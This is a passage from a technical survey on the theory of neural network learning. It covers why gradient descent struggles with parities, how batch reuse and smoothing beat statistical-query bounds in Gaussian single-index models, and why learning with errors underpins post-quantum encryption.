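To explain this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured how much the population gradient depends on the secret. Fix the network's weights at any values, and compute the gradient for each of the $2^n$ possible parities. The variance of these gradients, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}\ \le\ \frac{G^2}{2^n},$$

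where $G^2$ bounds the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output. As with small parities, the target enters the gradient only through correlations with the label, and no function can correlate strongly with many parities at once. The average over the $2^n$ possible targets is therefore tiny.

For n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion parities, and the gradient for a typical secret differs from the mean by at most about G/33,000. By the rough $1/s^2$ rule, detecting a difference of that size takes about a billion examples, while elimination needs 40. The bound holds for every architecture, including deeper or wider networks.

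The theorem describes the exact average gradient at one setting of the weights. To conclude that a whole training run fails, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that each gradient carries an arbitrary error, though one far smaller than machine precision. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result beyond parities to any class of targets that are almost pairwise independent and to any regular loss function, unless someone carefully tunes the input distribution. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) describes such an exception for parities in which the number of secret bits is proportional to n. Every gradient method of finite precision fails on uniform inputs, but unbalanced inputs can reveal the secret bits, as they do for small parities.

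*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that full-batch gradient descent cannot learn parities in polynomially many steps, even when the loss landscape has no bad local minima. The proof does not cover stochastic methods, for which the answer can be very different.

### A network that runs another algorithm

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD on a suitable network can learn any class of functions that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from polynomially many examples. SGD trains on one example at a time and reaches almost the same accuracy as that algorithm. The network has polynomial size and specially chosen starting weights. Its designer needs to know which algorithm to imitate, but not which function is the target. One design can even cover every problem learnable within fixed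 polynomial limits on examples and time. With such a network, SGD can learn parities of any size by imitating Gaussian elimination.

The construction uses the fact that a network of polynomial size can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Some of the weights serve as memory, and the rest of the network performs the algorithm's steps. The designer arranges the connections so that the gradient on each new example changes the memory as the algorithm requires.

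A network with a single weight shows how a gradient step can store data. Suppose the network's output is $w\,x_i$, the loss is minus the label times the output, and the bits are again written as +1 and −1. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 1, one step on a single example sets w to $y\,x_i$, so the weight holds one exact bit of information about that example. But for every parity of two or more bits, $y\,x_i$ averages to zero over the whole distribution, so a step along the population gradient would leave w at 0.

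Abbe and Sandon argue that full gradient descent cannot do the same because of this loss of detail. They prove that, for large enough n, it fails on parities with any network of polynomial size and any starting weights if it takes fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps and each step includes Gaussian noise of variance at least $2^{-n/10}$. At n = 1,000, these limits would be about $10^{30}$ steps and a variance of about $10^{-30}$. Errors that small in the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination. SGD on the constructed network tolerates much larger errors in its weights, up to $1/(n^2T)$, where T is the number of steps.

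### Batch size against precision

Abbe and colleagues later showed that the batch can contain more than one example, as long as the rounding error $\rho$ in the gradient is below $1/(8b)$ for a batch of $b$ examples. Their method counts how many examples in the batch give a "yes" to a yes-or-no question. The average answer is always a multiple of $1/b$, so if the error is less than half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact count.

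The network can use such counts to extract a complete example from the averages. It counts how many examples in a batch start with 0 and how many with 1, then picks 0 or 1 at random in proportion to the counts. It does the same for each following bit, with a fresh batch each time. Eventually only one example in a batch matches the bits chosen so far, and the network can read the rest of that example from the averages. With uniform bits and b = 1,000, this takes about ten bits. Once the network has extracted enough examples, it can run any algorithm on them.

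Coarser rounding can erase a single example's contribution to the average, which is only $1/b$. If the batch is also large enough for the sampling error to be smaller than the rounding error, an SQ algorithm could obtain everything in the rounded averages. This requires $b$ to exceed $\log n/\rho^2$ by a sufficient constant factor. For gradients between −1 and 1 and a rounding error of 0.001, SGD has full power with batches of up to 124 examples and only SQ power with batches above roughly $10^6 \log n$. Abbe and colleagues don't determine its power for batch sizes in between.

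The same results hold for full-batch gradient descent on m stored examples, with m in place of b. The power therefore depends on whether the gradient is precise enough to preserve information about individual examples, not on the randomness of SGD.

Precision alone isn't enough, because the network must also be built to use it. Abbe and colleagues use an activation function made of five straight pieces, one of them flat, which makes it easier to keep weights fixed when they shouldn't change. The more familiar ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$, would also work, but only if the designer froze some of the weights. Abbe and Sandon also show that SGD fails on parities when the starting weights are slightly randomised, the learning rate is small and a little noise is added at every step, unless the loss has very large derivatives. It also fails if each step changes too few weights. If each weight is stored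 in about $\log n$ bits, SGD must change at least on the order of $n/\log n$ weights per step to learn parities.

### The cost of symmetry

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, call the constructed architecture "carefully crafted" and ask what more regular networks can learn. In an ordinary fully connected network, every input position connects to the first layer in the same way, and the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, so the positions are interchangeable before training. If training can learn the parity of the first 15 of 30 bits, it must therefore learn the parity of any other 15 equally often.

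There are about 155 million such sets, and their parities are uncorrelated, so the gradient contains almost no information about which one is the target. The argument is much weaker when the secret set contains very few of the bits, or all or nearly all of them, because there are only 435 parities of 2 bits out of 30, 435 of 28 bits, and one of all 30.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà turned this into an exact condition for noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks. Training can do noticeably better than a trivial prediction only if the target correlates with a parity of k bits, or of all but k bits, where k does not grow with n. When the condition holds, two layers are enough, so adding depth doesn't let networks noticeably beat the trivial prediction on any more targets.

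Proving limits for SGD on individual examples is harder, because such proofs have to exclude networks like the one Abbe and Sandon built. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove one such limit under a cryptographic assumption. The target is the sum of n random signs modulo 8, with Gaussian noise added to each label. If the starting weights are Gaussian, flipping the signs of some inputs doesn't affect how well training works, so a network that learned this sum would also learn it after an unknown set of sign flips. That would solve learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem that some cryptography assumes is hard.

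Barzilai and Shamir prove, without a cryptographic assumption or artificial noise, that plain SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions of a hidden direction from polynomially many examples. These functions are continuous analogues of parities. The proof assumes that rare, extremely large gradients do not dominate training. They also point out that SGD on a specially constructed network can learn parities, so the SQ bound cannot fully explain why ordinary networks fail to learn them.

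### Starting weights and the parity of all the bits

The symmetry argument does not apply to the parity of all n bits because there is only one such parity, which an SQ algorithm can output without making any queries. Networks still often fail to learn it. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that success depends on the distribution of the starting weights.

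Suppose each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability. A neuron's weighted sum then equals n minus twice the number of positions where the input and the weight have different signs. Flipping one input bit changes this sum by 2 and flips the parity, so the sum determines the parity, up to a sign that depends only on the neuron's weights. Training only has to combine these sums correctly. With an activation function that caps each neuron's output at 5, a network whose number of neurons is proportional to $n^2$ can learn the full parity perfectly in one step of full gradient descent on the output weights. Larger networks can also learn parities that leave out a bounded number of bits.

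With Gaussian starting weights, a neuron's sum no longer separates odd from even in this way. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network then needs exponentially many steps to do noticeably better than guessing. They show that the gradients from real labels and from random labels differ so little that the two training runs stay close together. They assume the loss is minus the label times the output.

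They also studied cases in between by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to weights of +1 or −1. Learning provably still works if $\sigma$ is at most of order $1/n$, but provably fails under the same loss if $\sigma$ is a large enough constant. The noise shifts each neuron's sum by about $\sigma\sqrt n$, which is 0.7 for $n=50$ and $\sigma=0.1$, while the sums for odd and even inputs are 2 apart.

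Their experiments used a different loss and a network with three hidden layers, all of them trained. At n = 50, the network learned to some extent with $\sigma$ at 0.1 and 0.2 but not with much larger values. With longer inputs, even 0.1 and 0.2 prevented learning, as one would expect if the blur grows with $\sqrt n$. Setting a share of the weights to zero also failed at n = 50, as did drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. A weight of zero hides a bit from the neuron, and a weight of 2 makes flipping one bit look like flipping two.

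Shoshani and Shamir (*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, 2025) proved a similar failure for any fixed parity of enough bits, even one that leaves out many of the input bits. With equal starting weights, the slope of a neuron depends on a majority vote, as in the earlier analysis of small parities. The correlation between a majority vote of n bits and their parity shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so it is of order 0.1 for 100 bits. With Gaussian starting weights, the mean squared correlation with a parity of k bits is below $6e^{-k/4}$, so the typical correlation for k = 100 is less than 0.00001.

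From this, Shoshani and Shamir derive that gradient descent with Gaussian noise needs a number of steps exponential in k. But the constants in the theorem are large. With starting weights of variance 1, a million steps and a network just wide enough to represent the full parity, the theorem applies only at about 2,200 bits or more. In experiments, training already fails at a few dozen bits, so the theorem explains the failures on large parities but not those on much smaller ones.

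Starting weights of +1 or −1 are easy to choose, but they help only when the secret set contains almost all the bits. The weights are independent draws from one distribution, so the symmetry argument still rules out learning the parity of an unknown set of half the bits.

### What ordinary training finds

Because of the universality theorem, any proof that SGD fails at an efficiently learnable problem must restrict the network, its starting weights or the precision of its gradients. The theorem does not make elimination easier to discover, because whoever builds the network has to put the learning algorithm into it beforehand. SGD then supplies the data and the memory updates. No published experiment shows a network with ordinary starting weights developing such a mechanism by itself.

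Recent experiments suggest that training on answers alone doesn't find even much simpler solutions. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small four-layer transformers that had to give the parity immediately, and were trained only on the final answer, reached 66% accuracy on 8 bits and 50% on longer inputs. When training also supplied running targets, transformers that still wrote no intermediate steps solved the task in 15 of 18 runs, so such models can represent the solution. Other models learned to write out intermediate steps and were perfectly accurate on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased those steps.

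Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen a similar effect with images in 2017. Each example was k small pictures, each showing a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. Training on the label alone became much slower as k grew, until they saw no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that were also trained to predict the slope of each line learned within 2,500 steps.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this for parities where the number of secret bits k is proportional to n. Without intermediate targets, no gradient-type method that uses polynomially many examples and queries does better than chance. When trained on a staged curriculum of intermediate results, a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers learns to output the parity directly. Each stage takes slightly more than $n^2$ examples. For 32 secret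 bits out of 64, that would be five stages of about 4,000 examples each, ignoring constants.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for parities of a few bits in a simplified one-layer transformer. They also trained transformers on other step-by-step tasks, such as adding a sequence of numbers modulo a fixed number. As these models absorbed more of the steps into their weights, they became less accurate on inputs from a different distribution. As with the worked solutions for small parities, someone who already knows the secret bits has to write the intermediate results.

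The symmetry limits assume independent random starting weights, so they do not directly cover further training of a pretrained network. A pretrained model can also help without any further training. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, used a language model to generate short programs to explain a set of labelled examples. They ran each program on held-out examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. On several tasks, including variants of parity, this often recovered the exact rule from 200 examples, while transformers trained by SGD on the same data fitted the examples but did not generalise reliably. The method depends on the model generating the right program within a limited number of tries, which is much more likely for a rule with a simple description than for a parity over a random subset of positions.

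## Finding one hidden direction in Gaussian data

When the hidden structure is a direction in space, a guess can be partly right, unlike a guess at a parity, which predicts no better than chance if even one of the bits is wrong. How hard the direction is to learn therefore depends on how much a poor guess already reveals. Theorists had proved a lower bound on the number of examples that correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithms need to find the direction, and they often treated it as the limit for gradient descent too. In 2024 researchers showed that training can succeed with far fewer examples than this bound by using each example twice.

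### The model and its two exponents

In a Gaussian single-index model, each input x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The label depends on x only through its projection on a hidden direction $\theta$, a vector of length 1:

$$y=g(\theta\cdot x)+\text{noise}.$$

The function $g$ is called the link function. In phase retrieval, for example, $g(z)=z^2$, so the label gives the size of the projection but not its sign. A multi-index model has a few hidden directions instead of one. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) states that about $d$ examples are enough to find $\theta$ with unlimited computing time. One can search a fine grid of candidate directions for the one that best fits the labels, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with $d$.

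A fast algorithm has to improve a guess gradually. Let w be a neuron's weight vector, also of length 1, and let $m=w\cdot\theta$ be its overlap with the hidden direction. At a random start, m is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Hermite polynomials make it possible to calculate how much information such a small overlap provides. The first three are

$$He_1(z)=z,\qquad He_2(z)=z^2-1,\qquad He_3(z)=z^3-3z.$$

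On Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, even when one is applied to $w\cdot x$ and the other to $\theta\cdot x$. For two of the same degree k,

$$\mathbb E\big[He_k(w\cdot x)\,He_k(\theta\cdot x)\big]=k!\,m^k.$$

Suppose the label is $He_3(\theta\cdot x)$ and the neuron outputs $He_3(w\cdot x)$. The average product of label and output is 6 when $w=\theta$, but about 0.0002 when $w$ is at a random start.

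Any reasonable link function can be written as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. The information exponent p is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight, not counting the constant term. It is 1 for the ReLU function, 2 for $z^2$ and $|z|$, and k for $He_k$. The higher p is, the less the label correlates with a poor guess at the hidden direction.

The generative exponent $p_*$ is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. For example, let $y=He_3(z)$ with $z=\theta\cdot x$. The label is uncorrelated with $z$ and with $z^2-1$, so its information exponent is $p=3$. Its square does correlate with $z^2-1$, since $\mathbb E[y^2(z^2-1)]=36$. If we weight each example by its squared label, the average squared projection is 7 along the hidden direction and 1 along any perpendicular direction. The cubed label correlates with $z$, since $\mathbb E[y^3z]=324$,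 so $p_*=1$.

Every polynomial link function has a generative exponent of 1 or 2. It is 2 when the polynomial is even, because $\theta$ and $-\theta$ then produce the same labels and no transformation can distinguish them. Some other functions have higher exponents. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* gives the example $g(z)=z^2e^{-z^2}$, for which both exponents are 4. When the label is 0.2, $z^2$ is 0.26 with probability 68% or 2.54 with probability 32%. The average of $z^2$ is then exactly 1, the same as without the label. This is true for every label value, so transforming the label doesn't help.

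### One pass over the data

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the information exponent p in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, which studies one-pass SGD, where each example is used for only one step. They proved that the number of examples needed is of order d for p = 1, $d\log d$ for p = 2 and $d^{p-1}$ for larger p. Their upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

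A short calculation by Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, shows where the exponent comes from. Since the average loss depends on the overlap through $m^p$, its slope toward the hidden direction is proportional to $m^{p-1}$. The gradient from a single example has length of about $\sqrt d$, nearly all of it noise. With the best learning rate at each point, the overlap then grows according to

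$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx\frac{m^{2p-3}}{d},$$

where t counts examples and constants are left out. For p = 3, starting from $m=1/\sqrt d$, this takes about $d^2/2$ examples. At d = 1,000 that is 500,000, and three quarters of them go into raising the overlap from 0.03 to 0.06.

Ben Arous and colleagues call this early stage the search phase. Once the overlap reaches a fixed size, the rest of the descent needs only about d more examples. When p is 2 or more, the search therefore uses almost all of the data.

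Their proof holds the weight vector at length 1 and assumes a small learning rate, but Barzilai and Shamir showed in February 2026 that these restrictions don't cause the slow search. They proved that plain SGD needs at least about $d^{p-1}$ examples even with unrestricted weights and learning rates of up to roughly $d^{-1/2}$. The earlier analysis required a learning rate of about $d^{-p/2}$. For p = 3 and d = 1,000, that is 0.00003, compared with 0.03 in the new analysis. Their bound covers two-layer networks, and also deep ones if rare, extreme gradients don't dominate and the first layer is much narrower than the input. It assumes bounded labels, a loss equal to minus the label times the output, and a fresh example at every step.

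### Smoothing the loss

Damian and colleagues reduced the requirement to about $d^{p/2}$ examples by averaging the loss over many random perturbations of the weights before computing the gradient. Their method still uses each example once.

This helps because it removes the flat region around zero overlap. Take p = 3, where the average loss depends on $m^3$. If a perturbation shifts the overlap by a random amount s, equally likely to be positive or negative, the average becomes

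$$\mathbb E\big[(m+s)^3\big]=m^3+3m\,\mathbb E[s^2].$$

The first term is almost flat near m = 0, but the second has a definite slope there. Rescaling the perturbed weights to length 1 weakens the signal, but the averaging weakens the noise more.

If $\lambda$ is the length of the perturbation relative to the weights, the search needs about $d^{p-1}/\lambda^{2p-4}$ examples. The proof allows $\lambda$ up to $d^{1/4}$, or 5.6 for d = 1,000, so the perturbed weights point mostly in random directions. At that value, the number of examples needed for p = 3 falls from 1,000,000 to about 31,600. The analysis covers a single neuron and assumes the link function is known. Damian and colleagues based the idea partly on evidence that the noise in ordinary small-batch SGD has a similar smoothing effect, but their theorem covers only explicit smoothing.

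The new requirement matched a known lower bound. A CSQ algorithm needs a tolerance of about $d^{-p/4}$ unless it makes exponentially many queries, and setting the tolerance equal to the sampling error $1/\sqrt n$ gives $n\approx d^{p/2}$. *SGD learning on neural networks* had conjectured that gradient descent could not beat this bound even if it reused its data.

However, Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka had already described a fast algorithm that did better in 2020. It learns any polynomial of a few hidden directions from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. It selects the examples with unusually large labels and looks for directions in which those inputs have an unusual spread. Selecting examples by label size transforms the label, which a CSQ algorithm can't do. It was unclear whether gradient descent on the squared loss could do anything equivalent.

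### Why a second step brings in the squared label

Consider one neuron with output $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, and keep only the part of the squared loss that contains the label, $-y\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$. Let $u=w\cdot x$ be the neuron's input on one example. A gradient step on that example with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$w'=w+\eta\,y\,\sigma'(u)\,x.$$

On the same example, the neuron's input is now

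$$w'\cdot x=u+\eta\,\|x\|^2\,y\,\sigma'(u)\approx u+\eta d\,y\,\sigma'(u),$$

because the squared length of x is close to d. The next gradient step moves the weights in the direction $y\,\sigma'(w'\cdot x)\,x$. Expanding $\sigma'$ around u gives

$$y\,\sigma'(w'\cdot x)\,x\approx y\,\sigma'(u)\,x+\eta d\;y^2\,\sigma'(u)\,\sigma''(u)\,x.$$

The first term of the expansion is an ordinary correlation with the label $y$. The second contains $y^2$, although the loss function hasn't changed, and later terms contain $y^3$ and higher powers. For $He_3$, squaring the label lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, and cubing it lowers the exponent to 1.

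A second step on a fresh example $\tilde x$ doesn't have this effect. The first step shifts the neuron's input on $\tilde x$ by $\eta\,y\,\sigma'(u)\,(x\cdot\tilde x)$, which contains the old example's label, not the new one's. The shift is also much smaller, because the dot product of two random examples in 1,000 dimensions is typically about ±32, while that of an example with itself is about 1,000.

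Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) discovered this mechanism in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* and called it "hidden progress". After the first step, the weights may still have no overlap with the hidden direction, but the neuron's response to each training example already depends on that example's label. They proved that two steps on the same batch of order d examples are enough to find any direction that correlates linearly with some polynomial of the label, provided the activation function is smooth and the learning rate and weight decay are suitable.

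They also simulated a single ReLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions, with batches of 15,000 examples. When the label was $He_3$, two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap with the hidden direction, while training on fresh batches of the same size did not. When the label was $He_4$, which is even, neither method found the direction. No transformation of an even label correlates linearly with the projection, so the overlap has to grow from its small starting value, which takes more steps as d increases.

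### Learning polynomials from about d examples

Dandi and colleagues proved that training finds some overlap with the hidden direction, but only for some polynomials, and some overlap does not guarantee accurate predictions. Lee and colleagues extended the result to all polynomials. They proved that, for any polynomial link function, some power of the label has an information exponent of at most 2, and that the polynomial's degree limits how high this power must be. While learning the direction, their algorithm uses each batch for two steps and then draws a fresh one. It also works for even polynomials, because it runs long enough for a small overlap to grow. Luca Arnaboldi and colleagues independently proved a similar result about finding the direction.

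The next table gives the number of examples for d = 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last column is the lower bound for general statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which may transform the label in any way.

| Link function | p | $p_*$ | One pass | CSQ bound, reached by smoothing | Two steps per batch | SQ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $He_3$ | 3 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
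| $He_4$ | 4 | 2 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $He_5$ | 5 | 1 | 1 trillion | 32 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 million |

For the three polynomials, training on reused batches needs far fewer examples than the CSQ bound and comes close to the minimum for any method. For the last function, reuse gives no advantage over a single pass because transforming the label doesn't lower the exponent.

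The factors left out of the table matter at d = 1,000. Bruna and Hsu give the guarantee for Chen and Meka's algorithm as $d(\log d)^k$ examples for a polynomial of degree k. For degree 3, the factor $(\log d)^3$ is about 330, while the CSQ bound for $He_3$ is only 32 times d. The constants in Lee and colleagues' theorem also grow exponentially with the degree. The theorems therefore show how the number of examples needed grows with d, but not what that number is at d = 1,000. In the simulation by Dandi and colleagues, 3d examples were enough to find some overlap with the hidden direction for $He_3$, which suggests that the real factor can be small.

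Lee and colleagues' proof also needs a special training procedure. It trains the first layer before the second and uses polynomial activation functions with random coefficients, so that some neurons pick out the right power of the label. After each pair of steps, the weights move only part of the way to their new values.

Their experiment was closer to ordinary practice. They trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on $He_3$ labels, taking 16,384 steps on one fixed set of examples. The error on new data became small once the number of examples was roughly proportional to $d$. One-pass SGD on the same network didn't find the direction even with on the order of $d^2$ examples. Nearly all the proofs in this area treat the layers separately. Bruna and Hsu name one exception, Margalit Glasgow's proof that standard small-batch SGD on a two-layer network learns the parity of two bits from about $d$ examples.

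Repeated passes over the same data are common in practice, so the one-pass bound may matter little for many real training runs. Dandi and colleagues add that real data sets contain many similar examples, so they expect even a single pass to behave like repeated passes.

### The learning rate decides which exponent applies

The squared label enters the second step with a factor of $\eta d$. If the learning rate is much smaller than $1/d$, this term is too weak to matter, and reusing the batch gains nothing. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, worked out the transition. Let $p_i$ be the information exponent of the i-th power of the label. With suitable activation functions and two steps per batch, the number of examples needed is about

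$$\min_i\ (\eta d)^{-2(i-1)}\,d^{\max(p_i-1,\,1)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the first of the two steps and can be at most of order $1/d$.

For $He_3$ and d = 1,000, gradient descent needs 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.001. Dividing the rate by ten multiplies the requirement by 100, to 100,000. At a rate of about 0.00003, the requirement reaches 1,000,000, the same as for a single pass, and lowering the rate further doesn't increase it. The proof includes a matching lower bound, so in this setting a small learning rate does lose the benefit of reusing examples.

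Tsiolis and colleagues also found a way to bring in the squared label without a second step on the same weights. Their "alternating SGD" updates the neuron's output weight a on an example, then uses the new a to update w on the same example. The first update adds $\eta\,y\,\sigma(u)$ to a. The second multiplies this by the label again, which produces a term with $y^2$. Ordinary SGD computes both gradients at the old parameters, so the term doesn't appear. For $He_3$, the method needs about $d^2$ examples when the output weight's learning rate is below $d^{-1/2}$, and close to d when the rate is near 1. In a simulation in 50 dimensions, the number of examples needed stayed constant up to a critical rate and then fell steadily, as predicted.

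Nirmit Joshi, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Nathan Srebro had shown earlier that one-pass training can also beat the CSQ bound with a loss function other than the squared error. The bound therefore depends on a particular combination of loss, step size and use of the data, and any of several small changes can allow training to beat it.

Whether reusing data still helps is less clear when the steps are extremely small and training uses the whole data set at every step. Dandi and colleagues expect that it does, because the neuron's responses would still come to depend on the labels. Tsiolis and colleagues note that the best proven guarantees for such training still depend on the information exponent. Those guarantees are only upper bounds, so they leave the question open.

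### The limit set by the generative exponent

When an algorithm can change the label, the limit in the table's last column applies. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent, $p_*$, and proved that SQ algorithms need about $d^{p_*/2}$ examples, or $d$ if that is larger. Low-degree tests have the same threshold, and the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches it. When $p_*$ is above 2, fast algorithms therefore appear to need more than the roughly $d$ examples that suffice with unlimited computing time.

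Batch reuse alone doesn't reach this limit when $p_*$ is above 2. Lee and colleagues' network needs about $d^{p_*-1}$ examples, which is the one-pass formula with the generative exponent in place of the information exponent. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* closes the gap by using a generalised gradient that can transform the label, for instance through batch reuse, and averaging it over random perturbations of the weights, as smoothing does. A two-layer network trained this way recovers the direction from about $d^{p_*/2}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, for every generative exponent.

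The paper's experiment used the label $z^2e^{-z^2}$, and the number of examples needed grew roughly as $d^2$, as the theory predicts for an exponent of 4. The method needs fewer examples when the direction is sparse. If only $k$ coordinates of $\theta$ are nonzero and $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$, about $k^{p_*}$ examples are enough, which again matches an SQ lower bound. With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and an exponent of 4, the number needed falls from a million to 10,000.

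None of these polynomial-time methods learns from fewer examples than the SQ bound. According to Bruna and Hsu, noisy gradient descent on extremely wide networks does, needing only the information-theoretic minimum number of examples. But it needs exponential memory or running time, so it is consistent with a limit on fast algorithms.

The new limit is still unproven for gradient descent because it relies on the same conversion of tolerance into examples as the CSQ bound. Barzilai and Shamir cite a problem where that conversion fails, which is finding a hidden vector in noisy copies of a d-by-d matrix. Under the SQ bound, about $d^2$ copies should be needed, but gradient methods succeed with about d. The low-degree bound supports the same threshold as the SQ bound, but it is also only a heuristic. Rapidly oscillating periodic link functions are a known exception, since some fast algorithms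 can learn them.

Even so, the SQ bound has better support than the CSQ bound had in 2023, when Chen and Meka's algorithm had already beaten the CSQ bound for polynomials. For non-periodic link functions with $p_*$ above 2, the best algorithms described here, including one designed for the problem and one that trains a network, reach $d^{p_*/2}$ but do not beat it.

### Several hidden directions

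In multi-index models, one-pass SGD can learn directions in stages, as it does with the staircase labels on random bits. If the label has no simple term to start from, SGD can need many examples. Barzilai and Shamir give the example of a product of p bounded functions, each with average zero and each applied to a different one of p perpendicular directions. Its information exponent is p, so plain SGD needs about $d^{p-1}$ examples, even with a deep network that meets their conditions.

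Reusing batches removes the need for stages in many cases. Dandi and colleagues tested a label that depended on two hidden directions. After the first was learned, finding the second still required a leap of degree 3. One-pass training found only the first direction, while two steps on the same batch found both.

Symmetry remains an obstacle. Suppose the label is $h(z_1)+h(z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the projections on two hidden directions. If $h$ is even, flipping the sign of either projection leaves the label unchanged. If $h$ is not even, swapping the two projections still leaves the label unchanged, and reuse can reveal the sum of the two directions but not their difference within a bounded number of steps. Bruna and Hsu report that researchers have extended the generative exponent to several directions and found algorithms that match the corresponding low-degree lower bound.

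The product $z_1z_2z_3$ shows why these gains don't carry over to sparse parities. No transformation of this label correlates linearly with any of the three projections, because flipping the signs of two of them leaves the product unchanged. But the size of the label is informative. If we weight each example by its squared label, the average squared projection is 3 along each hidden direction and 1 along any direction perpendicular to all three. When the inputs are random signs, the product is a parity of three bits and its square is always 1, so a second step on the same batch can't extract any more information from it.

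## Recovering secrets from noisy linear equations

Gaussian elimination finds large parities that ordinary gradient descent misses, but it fails when the equations' answers contain small random errors. Much of modern encryption relies on that failure. One kind of artificial neuron is equally hard to learn. Researchers have trained transformers directly on these noisy equations to see whether the models can find the secret.

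### What errors do to elimination

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of finding a secret list of n whole numbers from noisy linear equations. Each equation multiplies each secret number by a known random coefficient, then adds up the products and a small random error. All arithmetic is modulo some number q, so only the remainder after division by q counts.

Here is a small example with q = 17, two secret numbers x and y, and errors of −1, 0 or +1:

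$$\begin{aligned}5x+2y&\approx 4\\ 8x+13y&\approx 13\\ x+6y&\approx 1\\ 12x+7y&\approx 12\end{aligned}$$

The secret is x = 3 and y = 11. The exact answers would be 3, 14, 1 and 11, so three of the four are off by one.

Suppose someone treats the first two equations as exact. Subtracting 5 times the first from the second removes x and leaves 3y = 10 modulo 17, which gives y = 9 and x = 4. These values satisfy both equations but miss the third answer by 6 and the fourth by 3. The subtraction multiplied the first equation's error by 5, so two errors of size 1 became one of size 6, more than a third of the range. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination repeats this step so often that the final answers are practically random.

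With two unknowns, one can test all 289 pairs. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging encryption keys, the secret has 512 entries with seven possible values each, so there are more than $10^{432}$ candidates.

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the same problem with q = 2. Every error then flips the answer, so errors can be rare but not small. The simplest way to use elimination is to pick n equations and hope they are all correct. If a fraction $\eta$ of the answers is wrong, this works about once in $(1-\eta)^{-n}$ attempts. For n = 1,000 and 10% errors, that is roughly once in $10^{46}$ attempts.

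Known methods aren't much faster than the lucky-draw method. Mao gives the best running times as $e^{\Theta(\eta n)}$ when errors are rare, which matches the lucky-draw method up to a constant in the exponent, and $2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$ when a constant share of answers is wrong. Researchers conjecture that LPN stays hard even at an error rate of order $(\log n)^2/n$. At that rate the lucky-draw method takes time of about $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is only slightly slower than polynomial, so the conjecture leaves little room for improvement. The sparse version, noisy k-XOR, becomes easier at low noise. Mao cites an algorithm by Chen, Shu and Zhou that needs fewer equations in that case than low-degree bounds suggest.

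The problem is also easier when the secret has few nonzero entries. Barak and colleagues trained networks that learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50 from labels that were 49% wrong. This is a small case of LPN, with only 19,600 possible secrets.

### Why encryption uses noisy equations

Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005 together with an encryption scheme. The four equations above can serve as a public key, which anyone may see. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them. Adding the first and third, for example, gives 6x + 8y ≈ 5. The sender transmits this equation unchanged for a 0, or first adds 8 (about half of 17) to the right-hand side for a 1.

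The recipient knows the secret and calculates that 6x + 8y is exactly 4. If the answer in the message is 5, the difference is 1, which is close to zero, so the bit is 0. If the answer is 13, the difference is 9, which is close to half of 17, so the bit is 1. Adding a few equations together keeps the total error small, so someone who has the secret can still read the bit. Anyone else would have to tell noisy equations from random ones, which is the detection version of LWE.

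Regev also proved that a fast algorithm for random LWE instances would give a fast quantum algorithm for even the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. Nobody has shown that finding a planted clique in a random graph is as hard as the worst case of some problem. A large quantum computer could break the older RSA and elliptic-curve systems, but no known quantum algorithm can solve LWE efficiently in general. These properties made LWE a leading basis for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), most web browsers and servers already support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it too.

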